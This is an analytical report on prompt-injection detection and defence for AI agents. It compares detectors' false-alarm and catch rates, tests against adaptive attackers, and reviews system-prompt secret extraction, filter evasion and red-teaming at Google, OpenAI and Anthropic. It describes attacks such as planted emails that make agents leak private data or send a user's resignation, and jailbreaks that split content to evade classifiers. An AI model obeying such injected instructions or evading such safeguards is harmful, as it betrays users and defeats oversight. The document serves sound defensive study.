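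Akinrele and Gowda (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, found the same instability with ordinary prompts. They tested ProtectAI v2 as part of LLM Guard, a widely available toolkit. On a standard collection of injections, it caught more attacks at a 1% false-positive rate than the best detector they had built. On a collection whose harmless prompts contained suspicious-looking words, it caught none of the 339 attacks at that setting.

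### Tasks lost to false alarms

A false-positive rate measures how often a detector flags harmless tool outputs, but customers notice whether the agent finishes the job. When a detector flags an output, the application either withholds the text from the agent or stops to ask a person. Liu counts the task as stopped in both cases, which is slightly harsh because an agent can sometimes finish without one of the outputs.

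AgentDojo's tasks involve 339 / 97, or about 3.5, outputs each. If a detector flags a share *f* of harmless outputs and its flags are independent, the share of tasks with at least one flag is about

1 − (1 − *f*)^3.5.

ProtectAI v2 flagged 30.1% of harmless outputs. With an average of 3.5 outputs per task and independent flags, it would stop 1 − 0.699^3.5, or about 71%, of tasks in which nothing malicious happened. The measured figure was 69.1%. For PIGuard, the same formula gives about 70%, but the measured figure was 59.8%. PIGuard's flags seem to cluster within tasks, for example because it flags every output of a particular tool, and several flags in one task stop it only once. The formula also somewhat overestimates the share of tasks stopped because it uses the average task length, and tasks vary in length.

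By the same formula, a detector at the usual 1% standard stops about 3.5% of AgentDojo's tasks, and more when agents call more tools. Several detectors stopped fewer at their default thresholds, including the larger Prompt Guard 2 (2.1%) and Horizon-Labs (none). But the Horizon-Labs result covers only 339 outputs, and zero alarms in that many is consistent with a true rate of nearly 1%. On τ-bench, Horizon-Labs flagged 0.7% of outputs and stopped 1.6% of tasks, while ProtectAI v2 stopped 80.3% of tasks.

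False-positive rates carry over from one agent to another much better than detection rates do. The rank correlation between the detectors' false-positive rates on AgentDojo and τ-bench is 0.67, so about five in six pairs of detectors keep their order. False-positive rates on ordinary writing do not carry over to agents' tool outputs. ProtectAI v2 flagged only 1.2% of business emails and 0.5% of web pages, so a company that tested it on such text would have expected few false positives.

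The format of tool outputs accounts for part of the difference. They are records full of field names and punctuation, which look unlike prose. When Liu removed the field names from AgentDojo's outputs, PIGuard's false-positive rate fell from 20.0% to 6.7% and it caught as many attacks as before. Sheltron accepts a label for a text's source. Marking τ-bench's outputs as tool results, instead of leaving the source unspecified, cut Sheltron's false-positive rate from 85.6% to 4.4%. These changes take almost no effort, but they do not make a poor detector effective. Even without the field names, PIGuard caught only 3.0% of AgentDojo's attacks at 1% false positives.

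The shop can measure its own false-positive rate without writing any attacks, by running a detector over a few thousand ordinary tool outputs, having someone review what it flagged, and counting the conversations the detector would have stopped. This rate is also the figure that transfers best between agents, so measuring it is a sensible first test for ruling detectors out.

### What the detectors had learned

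PIGuard's developers published its training data, so Liu could search it for material from the tests. It contained 1,116 items from BIPIA, including complete emails and tables with attacks planted in them. BIPIA's attacks are split into a training half and a test half, and none of the test half appeared in PIGuard's training data. Liu's figure of 95.1% comes from the test half alone. Including the training half raises it only to 97.9%.

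PIGuard was therefore trained on the same kinds of attack, in the same kinds of email and table, as those in the test, but had not memorised the answers. This is a normal way to evaluate a model, but it only measures performance on data similar to the training data, and an agent's tool outputs are different from what PIGuard was trained on.

A second overlap let Liu test whether training on an attack helps PIGuard detect it when the surrounding text is different. PIGuard's training data also contained 53 of InjecAgent's 62 attacks, but as short standalone prompts. When InjecAgent's attacks appeared inside τ-bench's product records, PIGuard caught 52.1% of the outputs containing an attack from its training data and 55.8% of those containing a new one. Training on the attacks therefore gave no large advantage once the surrounding text changed, though with only nine new attacks, the test could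 have missed a small one.

By contrast, Liu searched the five parts of Horizon-Labs's training data that contain planted instructions and found no attacks from any of the tests. Those parts consist of documents and tool responses, so the detector was trained on the same form of text as the tests but not on their attacks.

Liu concludes that a detector works on text similar in form to its training text. The evidence is good but limited, because only PIGuard and Horizon-Labs publish enough data to check, and the search could find only exact copies. Other detectors fit the explanation less well. Sheltron's developers trained it on agent-style text, yet it caught only 20.1% of AgentDojo's attacks. Prompt Guard 2 did fairly well on both agent tests, although its documentation mentions no such training. Training on similar text seems to help a great deal, but it seems to be neither sufficient nor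 strictly necessary.

An experiment on false alarms supports Liu's explanation. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) trained three detectors and tested them on harmless prompts about security, such as a request for help writing instructions that resist hijacking. They then added 419 purpose-written harmless prompts of this kind to the training data of the two neural detectors. The stronger one's false-positive rate fell from 48.1% to 0.1% on similar purpose-written prompts, but only from 31.4% to 31.0% on security-related prompts from public collections, most of them written by real users. The detector had learned to accept the style of the new examples, but not to distinguish discussing an attack from making one.

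### When no threshold is good enough

Shire and Kim also tried every threshold setting on their three detectors, looking for an F1 score of at least 0.95 on an ordinary test and a false-positive rate of at most 10% on the 872 harmless prompts from public collections. F1 combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are real, and is high only when both are high. All three detectors could reach 0.95, and the stronger two exceeded 0.98, but none could reach 0.95 while meeting the false-positive target. Their lowest false-positive rates at an F1 of at least 0.95 averaged 22.6%, 24.1% and 27.7%.

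A higher threshold helps only if false alarms score lower than attacks. In one training run of the strongest detector, about a third of the harmless security-related prompts, including the purpose-written ones, scored 0.9 or more. Any threshold high enough to accept them would also have accepted many attacks.

This result covers only the three detectors that Shire and Kim trained. They ran existing detectors mainly at their default thresholds, where ProtectAI v2 caught 85.8% of attacks and flagged 21.6% of the harmless security-related prompts, while Prompt Guard 2 caught 36.9% and flagged 15.2%. Shire and Kim chose the harmless prompts because they were difficult, so the rates do not predict false alarms in ordinary use. The shop could probably tolerate this weakness because its customers seldom write about prompt injection, but a security company's help desk could not.

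Attacks can also have scores so low that no sensible threshold would catch them. Biswas (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, set thresholds for ProtectAI v2 and both versions of Prompt Guard 2 so that they flagged 1% of ordinary harmless prompts, and then kept those thresholds while changing the attacks. The share of attacks missed ranged from 1% for the larger Prompt Guard 2 on well-known jailbreaks to 97% for the smaller one on instructions hidden in documents. Biswas measured how sure the detectors were when they missed an attack:

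*S* = (1/*m*) × Σ (1 − *pᵢ*),

where *m* is the number of missed attacks and *pᵢ* is the score of each. A value of 1 means that the detector was certain that every missed attack was harmless. *S* was between 0.99 and 1.00 wherever there were enough misses to calculate it.

Part of this result follows from the method, as Biswas acknowledges. The thresholds were between 0.004 and 0.028, and an attack counts as missed only if its score is below the threshold, so *S* could not have been lower than 0.972. The missed attacks' average scores are stronger evidence, because they were about 0.001 to 0.007, well below most of the thresholds. If a company blocked texts with high scores and sent uncertain ones to a person, nobody would review these attacks, because they would not look uncertain.

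Biswas then reset the thresholds using harmless documents similar to those that carried the attacks. At 1% false positives, ProtectAI v2 still missed at least 98% of the hidden instructions. The larger Prompt Guard 2 missed 68% of those that inserted scams or misinformation and 96% of those that only changed how the model wrote its answer. Surrounding text also affected ProtectAI v2's average score for a set of harmless-sounding instructions, which was 0.52 when each stood alone and 0.07 when each was part of a document.

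There is no sign that the detectors were better at catching attacks that work than attacks that fail. When Biswas tried the hidden instructions on an open model with no other protection, 41% of them worked. The success rate was 38% for the attacks that ProtectAI v2 had missed and 46% for those it had caught. For the larger Prompt Guard 2, it was 44% for missed attacks and 37% for caught ones. These differences are within the margin of error.

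### Which instructions should count as attacks

Some of the low scores on BIPIA reflect disagreement about whether a detector should flag harmless requests. One group of BIPIA's attacks asks the model to do something harmless in itself but unrelated to the user's task. Liu found that PIGuard caught 93% of these, the first version of Prompt Guard caught 39%, and no other detector caught more than 20%. Biswas left similar items out of the study, arguing that a detector may be right to give a harmless request a low score.

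If the shop's support agent followed an unrelated request in a ticket, it would waste a reply and show that outsiders can steer it. But customers' tickets consist largely of requests, so a detector that flagged every instruction would make the agent useless. Whether an instruction is legitimate depends on what the user asked for, so it often cannot be judged from the text alone.

Liu therefore also tested two general-purpose language models as judges, giving each the user's request along with the tool output. At a 1% false-positive rate, they caught between 54% and 78% of attacks on the two agent tests, fewer than Horizon-Labs caught, and each judgment requires a call to a much larger model. Including the request did not close the gaps either. On BIPIA, one judge caught 69% of one group of attacks involving code, but only 1% of those that altered the answer to the user's own question. Liu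 had asked the judges to look for unrequested actions and did not try other wordings. Better wording might have caught more attacks, perhaps with more false alarms.

Every attack in these tests was fixed in advance. An adaptive attacker would lower the detection rates, so Liu treats them as upper bounds. The false-positive rates do not depend on the attacker. Detectors have also failed in real products. A 2025 flaw in Microsoft's office assistant (CVE-2025-32711) let an attacker's email past the company's injection detector and exposed private data, according to BeyondMachines' *Critical vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot AI called EchoLeak enabled data exfiltration*. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) records that Microsoft fixed the flaw and knew of no attacks on customers.

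## Nine prompt-injection defences tested against an adaptive attacker

An attacker whose planted ticket fails can rewrite it and file another, so tests on a fixed set of attacks overstate protection. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes tests of a late-2024 Claude model in AgentDojo. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. Testers then developed new attacks for that model, which succeeded 81% of the time on tasks not used to develop them. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) bypassed 12 published defences, most of them more than 90% of the time. The developers of most of the 12 had reported attack success rates near zero.

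### What an adaptive test must specify

A claim that a defence resists 90% of adaptive attacks means little unless the tester states what the attacker knows, how many attempts it gets and what feedback it receives. *AttriGuard* (2026), which proposes a defence for agents, specifies an attacker that reads a description of the defence, has 200 attempts per test case, and learns which tool calls the defence blocked but not what happened inside the model. By contrast, Shire and Kim state that the attacker in their detector tests receives no feedback and never adapts.

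In an experiment in *CoER* (2026), a trained attacker had at most three injections per task against a small open model. It succeeded in 38.75% of cases with full feedback and 29.57% with none, so withholding feedback helped but did not stop the attacks. This matters for the online shop, where someone who plants a ticket may never see the agent's reply, only whether a refund arrives.

The attacker's skill matters too. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) gave AI attackers up to 320 attempts to make a model call a specific tool unrelated to the user's request. They tested Google's models without the separate injection defences that normally surround them. Over the first 150 attempts, Gemini 4 Argon resisted three weaker Gemini models in all 100 scenarios. When Gemini 4 Argon was also the attacker, it resisted in 87 scenarios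 over the first 150 attempts and in 66 over all 320. A resistance figure can therefore become outdated when a better attacking model appears, even if the defence stays the same.

### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

If each attempt independently succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

An attack that works 1% of the time has a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of working at least once in 100 attempts. The chance passes 50% at the 69th attempt. If a better defence cuts the success rate to 0.1%, the attacker needs about 1,000 attempts for the same 63% chance, which may or may not deter them.

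Repeating an identical attack succeeds less often than the formula predicts. When CAISI tried five harmful tasks 25 times each, the average success rate rose from 57% for one attempt to 80% for 25. If each attempt had an independent 57% chance, at least one of the 25 would almost always succeed. Some attacks evidently keep failing however often the attacker repeats them.

The chance of success doesn't seem to fall in this way when the attacker revises the attack. In the tests by Kurakin and colleagues, Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted in 34% of scenarios after 150 attempts. If every later attempt had the same independent chance of success as the earlier ones, the figure after 320 attempts would be 0.34^(320/150), or 10%, which matches the measured result. For Gemini 4 Argon the same calculation gives 74%, against a measured 66%, though with 100 scenarios that gap could be chance. The formula therefore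 gives a reasonable estimate for a persistent attacker who adapts, but overestimates the success of one who only repeats the same attack.

### Three secrets and nine defences

In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) ran more than 20,000 attacks on a chatbot whose hidden instructions contained a secret login token, database ID and escalation code. Several of the researchers work for Swept AI, which sells this kind of testing, and the paper recommends the company's product.

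The attacker was a language model that suspected the secrets existed but did not know them. It could only send messages to the chatbot and read the replies. It made ten attempts per round for up to 500 rounds, and used the replies and scores from each round to plan the next. The attacker and the chatbot both ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro with its safety filters off.

A program scored each reply from 0 to 1. Each secret found in the reply added 0.30, the chatbot's persona name added 0.10, and each run of seven or more words copied from the hidden instructions added 0.05. Any score above zero counted as a leak. A score of 0.90, the total for all three secrets, counted as critical.

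| Defence | How it works | Round of first critical leak | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 9 | 1.00 |
| Input screening | Fixed patterns and a second language model check each message | 39 | 0.90 or more |
| Security rules | The instructions forbid revealing credentials | 49 | 0.90 or more |
| Delimiters | Tags mark the user's message as data | 84 | 0.90 or more |
| Instruction hierarchy | The instructions claim priority over the user | 247 | 0.95 or more |
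| Sandwich | Security rules stand at both ends of the instructions | 277 | 0.95 |
| All defences except the output filter | | None in 500 | 0.10 |
| Output filter | Code blocks replies that contain text from the instructions | None in 500 | 0 |
| All defences | | None in 500 | 0 |

Input screening and the four defences that relied on the chatbot's model to protect itself all failed when used alone. Only the two configurations with an output filter leaked nothing. Deep and colleagues ran each of these two configurations for 500 rounds three times and give the total as 15,000 attacks. Six runs of that length would make 30,000, so 15,000 is probably the figure for each configuration.

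A short test would have missed most of these failures. In the first 25 rounds (250 attacks), the undefended chatbot was the only one in the table to reach a critical score. The sandwich defence leaked once, with a score of 0.05. Feng and Stiller (2026), in *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage*, measured how easily a test of this size can miss a leak. They planted secrets in language models and recorded the reply to each of 4,096 prompts. In the 30 cases where at least one prompt leaked the secret, 256 randomly chosen prompts would have missed every leak 41% of the time on average.

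The table can't reliably rank the defences that broke, because each had only one extended run and the time until a rare event varies greatly by chance. Five equally strong defences, each with the same fixed chance of breaking in every round, would show a spread at least as wide as 39 to 277 about three times in four. An attacker that learns would narrow the spread somewhat, but a buyer still shouldn't conclude that the sandwich defence is better than plain security rules.

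The seventh row does not fit the paper's claim that every defence relying on the model eventually broke. With everything except the output filter in place, 23 of 5,000 attacks leaked something, but the highest score was 0.10, which means that no reply contained a secret. Deep and colleagues describe this as limiting the severity of leaks, but it also means the login token stayed secret, though in only one run. Of the study's results, this one most deserves repeating, because many companies already combine cheap defences.

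### Other models

Deep and colleagues also tested three models with their normal safety settings on, each attacking a copy of itself. Every model leaked all three secrets. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 took 10 rounds to reach a score of 1.00, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 took 300 rounds to reach its highest score of 0.90. Deep and colleagues credit Claude with greater resistance. Claude may instead have been a weaker or less willing attacker, and the experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations because each model was both attacker and target.

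This comparison covered only the undefended chatbot, so it doesn't show whether any of the eight defences would do better or worse on another model. A larger study, *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (Zoppi Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini, 2026), shows that the basic weakness is widespread. It included 363 models, but 17 could not be tested. The researchers gave each of the other 346 a random 16-character code and an instruction never to reveal it, similar to the security rules in the table. An AI attacker steered by a researcher obtained the code from 296 of them (86%). One success was enough to count a model as leaking.

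### Why the filter scored zero

The output filter blocked replies that contained text from the hidden instructions. The scorer counted a leak only when it found such text in the reply. The filter had therefore already removed almost every leak that the scorer could have counted, and the 15,000 attacks mainly confirmed that the filter's code worked.

If the model had reworded the instructions or encoded the token, the reply would have passed the filter but scored zero. The scorer could recognise an altered secret only if the change was in capitalisation. Because other disguised leaks counted as failures, the scores also steered the attacker away from them. Deep and colleagues acknowledge that their string matching misses paraphrased and encoded text. Their result therefore applies only to secrets repeated word for word.

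Studies that did test disguised leaks found that filters missed many of them. In *Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models* (2023), a filter that blocked any reply sharing five consecutive words with the hidden instructions cut successful extractions to 0% on three models, including GPT-4. When the researchers had other models disguise their output, the largest leaked nearly all of the hidden text in 68% to 80% of cases, and the smallest almost never did. The larger model was better at following the attacker's directions, so this kind of filter may be less effective on more capable models. In *Data Extraction Attacks in Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Backdoors* (2024), a filter cut word-for-word extraction of documents from 97% to 0%, but paraphrased extraction only from 65.4% to 43%.

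The 2024 competition described in *Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition* (Debenedetti, Rando and colleagues, 2024) came closest to the situation in the April study. Teams tried to protect a six-character secret with instructions, filters written in code and filters that used a language model. Other teams then attacked, and all 44 accepted defences failed at least once. The defenders knew which string to protect, but attackers could keep trying until something passed. Some attackers used a filter's reactions to confirm that they had found the real secret. Conversations in which the attacker sent more than one message succeeded about 7% of the time, compared with 3% for single messages. Deep and colleagues tested only single messages.

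Some leaks leave no text for a filter to match, even after decoding. Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026), in *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, gave models a secret number and asked them for unrelated, harmless content. The secret slightly changed what the models wrote, and a second model trained on such replies could infer the number. It recovered a four-digit secret exactly in 82% of cases with Claude Opus 4.6, although every model tested had refused direct requests for the secret. Long secrets were much safer, and with eight digits the best result was 41% of individual digits, compared with 10% by guessing. Against two of the eight models, the method did no better than chance on secrets of four digits or more.

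The shop can avoid most of this by keeping credentials out of the model's instructions, as Deep and colleagues also recommend. If the refund tool holds its own login token, the model never sees the token and cannot leak it. An output filter is then an easy second check against mistakes.

### Unlisted secrets and harmful actions

A login token is unusually easy to filter because the developer knows the exact string and no legitimate reply contains it. Most of what the shop needs to protect is harder to filter. A customer's address, for example, should appear only in replies to that customer, so a filter would have to check who is asking. It would also need an up-to-date list of every private fact in every order record and ticket.

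The study scored only the text of the chatbot's replies, so it did not measure harmful actions. A filter on replies also cannot stop a refund that the agent has already issued, or a secret that it has already sent through an approved channel such as email. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes a test that scores actions instead, with an attacker who knows the defence's rules. Testers would record how many attacks succeed, how many ordinary tasks the agent still completes and how often the defence requires a person's approval.

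The April study reports results only for attacks, so it has no equivalent of the last two measures and gives no false-positive rate. A filter that blocks text from the hidden instructions could also block a legitimate answer, for example if those instructions include the returns policy. The competition's organisers did check whether the defended models remained useful, and accepted only 44 of the 72 submitted defences.

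### Stopping common attacks and raising costs

A defence that fails against a determined attacker may still be worth having, since many attackers are not determined. It could stop people who copy known attacks from the internet and make other attackers work harder. The competition gives this argument some support, as only 4% of the 137,063 attack conversations succeeded and 30 of the 65 attacking teams never obtained a secret. *Gandalf the Red* (2025), which draws on a similar public game, reports that combining defences, narrowing what an application does and adapting to attackers can each improve the balance between security and usefulness.

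The extra cost to the attacker matters more if the shop also suspends suspicious accounts. The undefended chatbot leaked its secrets within 90 attacks, and the sandwich defence lasted about 2,770. If each attempt costs two cents, the attacker's bill rises from $1.80 to about $55, which would not deter anyone hoping to steal thousands of dollars. But if the shop suspends an account after 20 suspicious messages, the attacker needs about 139 accounts. The defence is then useful mainly because it gives the shop time to notice the attack.

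Better evidence would come from running the same attacker many times with and without the defence, and reporting the attempts and money spent before the first success. The shop's usage records could show what share of real attacks are unmodified copies of known ones, and how many of those the defence stops. Testers should also check whether a successful attack works elsewhere, because attackers who can reuse it need to develop it only once. CAISI found that the attacks its testers developed on AgentDojo's office tasks also worked in the benchmark's travel, messaging and banking environments.

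## Continuous attack testing by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic

A reusable attack keeps working until someone fixes the weakness behind it. Model developers are well placed to fix it because they can retrain the model, change the filters around it and send the new version to every customer. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all attack their own systems, fix what fails and attack again. They differ widely in how much they publish about the results, and most of their figures come from test environments.

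### Google: retraining Gemini on successful attacks

In Google DeepMind's tests of its Gemini models, a user asks for a summary of an email or calendar invitation that an attacker has written. The conversation also contains a private fact, such as a passport number. The attack succeeds only if Gemini calls a tool that passes this fact to the attacker. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) assume in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* that the attacker knows neither the private fact nor the earlier conversation, so a single injection has to work across hundreds of conversations.

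In every scenario, at least one of three automated attack methods produced an injection that worked against Gemini 2.0 Flash with no defences in more than 70% of the test conversations. Developing a highly successful injection cost less than $10.

Google then used the attacks as training material:

1. Researchers generate varied conversations involving different tools and private facts.
2. The automated attackers find injections that succeed in these conversations, and a language model expands them into thousands of variants.
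3. Gemini answers each successful attack again, this time with an added warning not to reveal private information. A separate check discards any answer that still obeys the attacker.
4. Google trains the next Gemini on the remaining answers and attacks it afresh.

The training data for Gemini 2.5 included attacks through the email tool but none through the calendar tool, so the calendar results measure how well the training carries over to an unfamiliar tool. The attack methods TAP and Actor-Critic produce ordinary language, while Beam Search adds random-looking text.

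| Tool and attack method | Attack success, Gemini 2.0 | Attack success, Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Email, TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% |
| Email, Actor-Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% |
| Email, Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% |
| Calendar, TAP | 100% | 94.6% |
| Calendar, Actor-Critic | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Calendar, Beam Search | 98.6% | 0% |

The average fell from 89% to 42%, but a real attacker would use the best method available. The best method still worked almost every time against the calendar tool.

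A fixed test made Gemini 2.5 look much more resistant. When Shi and colleagues replayed 1,799 prompts with injections developed against Gemini 2.0, the success rate fell from 92% on Gemini 2.0 to 18% on Gemini 2.5. They acknowledge that without new attacks they would have overestimated Gemini 2.5's resistance. A buyer who saw only the 18% would be badly misled, although it is not directly comparable with the 94.6%. The fixed set covered other tools and many injections, while 94.6% is the result for the single best injection in one scenario.

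The added warning from the third step also works as a defence by itself. In the calendar scenario, it cut TAP's success against Gemini 2.0 from 100% to 10.8%, a far larger effect than retraining had. Retraining and the warning together reduced it to 6.2%. Shi and colleagues suspect that the warning suits their simple test too well, since each attack needed only one extra tool call. The warning could also stop Gemini from sharing private data when the user wants it to.

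Google's researchers found no noticeable loss of general ability, and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about as well as other leading models on a public chatbot ranking. But a ranking can't show how the model would have scored without the training, and comparing Gemini 2.0 with 2.5 mixes the effect of the training with every other change between versions.

Google's own staff made all these measurements, using invented conversations and without the guardrails that surround Gemini in Google's products. Like the later tests by Kurakin and colleagues, the measurements don't show how often attacks succeed against the products people use.

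### OpenAI: an attacker trained against the Atlas browser

ChatGPT Atlas is a web browser with an agent that can read pages, click and type for the user. In October 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that social media users had already successfully attacked it with prompt injections. Two months later, OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) described how the company searches for such attacks itself.

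OpenAI trains a language model as the attacker through reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error that rewards success. The attacker can test an injection in a simulator, which runs the browser agent and returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacker uses this record to revise the injection, and repeats the process several times before settling on a final version. This gives OpenAI's attacker an advantage over outsiders, who never see the agent's full reasoning.

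The attacker found injections that made the agent carry out harmful tasks of tens or hundreds of steps. In one demonstration, a user asked for an out-of-office reply, but a planted email caused the agent to send the user's resignation to the chief executive instead.

OpenAI responds to these discoveries by training new versions of the agent on the attacks that defeat the current one, and by changing the surrounding monitoring, instructions and other safeguards. By December 2025 it had sent one retrained version to all Atlas users. The company also looks for attacks on real users and can imitate them in the same process to create new test cases.

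OpenAI's account doesn't give the attack success rate before or after retraining, the number of attacks found, or the time from discovery to repair, although it calls the process a "rapid response loop". It also doesn't report how often the safeguards interrupt ordinary tasks. OpenAI does report finding strategies that had not appeared in its human testing or in outside reports. This suggests that the search is useful, but it doesn't show how many weaknesses remain.

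OpenAI expects that nobody will fully solve prompt injection, and it advises users to stay logged out of websites where possible and to check each action the agent asks them to confirm. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*, reports that this has raised doubts about whether agents can ever operate safely on the open web.

Outside tests of OpenAI's models only partly fill the gap. VentureBeat cites a Promptfoo evaluation in which jailbreaks of GPT-5.2 succeeded 4.3% of the time at baseline and 78.5% over several turns of conversation. The evaluation covered the model, not the Atlas agent and its safeguards.

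### Anthropic: classifiers and paid attackers

Anthropic publishes far more numbers, and the most detailed are for its Constitutional Classifiers. These guardrails are meant to stop users from getting a model's help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Because the attacker in these tests is the user, the results are weak evidence about injections hidden in a support ticket, but they are still the best published record of what sustained paid testing can find.

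Anthropic writes a "constitution" that defines allowed and forbidden content, then uses it to generate training examples for the classifiers. The original system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), used one classifier for the user's messages and another for the model's replies. According to Anthropic, the system cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. It also used 23.7% more computing power and raised the refusal rate for harmless requests by 0.38 percentage points. A bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find flaws, produced one universal jailbreak, a single method that works across many forbidden questions.

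Later tests showed that attackers could evade the two classifiers by making each side of a conversation look harmless on its own. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) therefore built classifiers that judge each reply together with the message that prompted it. Evasion also made the model less useful to the attacker. Two of the evasive methods cut Claude Opus 4's accuracy on difficult science questions from 74% to 49% in one case and 32% in the other.

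Running a large classifier on every conversation is expensive, so the final system works in two stages. A probe, which is a simple formula applied to the model's internal activity as it writes, checks everything. It sends about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier, and the system combines their scores:

*z* = 0.55 × *z*(probe) + 0.45 × *z*(classifier).

If *z* is too high, the system refuses. Anthropic puts the added computing cost at roughly 1%.

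To test each version, Anthropic gave outsiders access to a protected model and eight forbidden questions, and offered a top reward of $25,000 to $35,000, depending on the campaign. An attack counted as a serious failure if it got the model to answer more than five of the questions in at least half as much detail as an unprotected model would. Language models graded the answers.

| System | Serious failures | Attempts | Failures per 1,000 attempts | Live traffic refused | Cost of the checks (older system = 100) |
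|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older system, rebuilt | 13 | 695,000 | 0.019 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Message and reply judged together | 2 | 226,000 | 0.009 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two stages, no probe | 5 | 569,000 | 0.009 | 0.036% | 28 |
| Final system | 1 | 198,000 | 0.005 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and found one serious failure, which took 30 hours to find. Nobody found an attack that made the system answer all eight questions in that much detail.

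One failure is too few to show that the final system is stronger than the version before it. If a campaign should produce λ failures on average, the chance of seeing one or none is

e^(−λ) × (1 + λ).

At the previous version's failure rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 1.7 failures on average, and one or none about 48% of the time. At the older system's rate, the chance of one or none would be about 12%. There is stronger evidence that the newer designs as a group outperform the older one. Together they had 8 failures in 993,000 attempts, less than half the older system's rate, and chance alone would produce a gap that large only about 5% of the time. However, this calculation assumes that failures are independent, and Anthropic changed the underlying model, some of the questions and the reward rules between campaigns.

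According to a footnote in the paper, expert testers outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system without the probe, using substantial effort and automated tools. The 569,000 bounty attempts had produced none. An unclaimed bounty therefore shows only that the people it attracted did not succeed.

Cunningham and colleagues also learned that faults in the surrounding software can let attacks through even if the classifier is perfect. They recommend testing the system end to end, as runtime-aware testing does.

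### Refusals on real traffic

Only the refusal rates in that table come from ordinary users' traffic. Anthropic ran the final system on requests to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026, without letting it block any. It would have refused 0.05% of them.

Anthropic describes the final system's 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop from the original 0.38%, but its rebuilt version of the older system refused only 0.073% of live traffic. The final system's rate is about a third lower than that, and two intermediate versions had slightly lower rates still. (The conference version of *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports 0.036% because it describes the two-stage system without the probe.) Anthropic also calls these refusals of harmless queries, but the paper counts all flagged queries, including any real attacks, so the share of traffic wrongly refused is at most 0.05%.

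Rates this low may depend on the narrow range of forbidden subjects. In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with classifiers that also cover cybersecurity, where attackers and defenders ask many of the same questions. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* (2026) reports that these safeguards activated in less than 5% of sessions on average. This figure is an upper limit and counts sessions, which can each contain many requests, so it can't be compared directly with the 0.05%. In early testing in Anthropic's products, Fable 5.2 had about 55% fewer blocks than Fable 5.1, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anthropic considers the newer safeguards equally robust.

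More than 1,000 hours of testing before the June release produced no universal jailbreak of Fable 5. Schneier (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* that someone bypassed the model's restrictions almost immediately. Both reports can be true because a bypass can work for one task without being universal. A customer needs to know which kind of failure a developer has ruled out.

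### Prompt injection by number of attempts

A system card is a developer's report on how it tested a model before release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, gives injection results that are closer to the online shop's problem. Fable 5.2 replaced Fable 5.1 in November.

Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems, based its benchmark on a public competition in which people planted instructions in material that agents would read (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026). *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) reports that 464 people made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 leading models, and that every model failed at least some of the time. From its competitions, Gray Swan selected 1,804 attacks that worked well across models and ran them in 37 scenarios.

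| Model | Attack succeeds within 1 attempt | Within 10 | Within 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

The best model from another developer, Gemini 3.7 Flash, had a rate of 9.2% within 15 attempts, and most others were between 24% and 53%. Gray Swan tested the Claude models without their specific protections against injection. The card leaves out models targeted in the competitions, because attacks tailored to a model would make it look worse than the rest. This makes the comparison fairer, but the attacks were still a fixed set.

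Anthropic also reports tests with Shade, Gray Swan's automated attacker. Shade had trained on the same scenarios it attacked, and it made 200 attempts at each. Anthropic's separate browser test allowed ten attempts per scenario and used attacks developed against an older Claude model. The table gives the results for Fable 5.1 and counts a scenario as broken if any attempt succeeded.

| Test | Successful attempts, no injection safeguards | Scenarios broken | Successful attempts, with safeguards | Scenarios broken |
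|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, earlier Shade | 9.26% | 31 of 40 | 2.05% | 18 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger Shade | 56.87% | 38 of 40 | 12.80% | 36 of 40 |
| Using a computer through its screen | 0.07% | 2 of 14 | 0.07% | 2 of 14 |
| Using a web browser | 2.64% | 10 of 110 | 0% | 0 of 110 |

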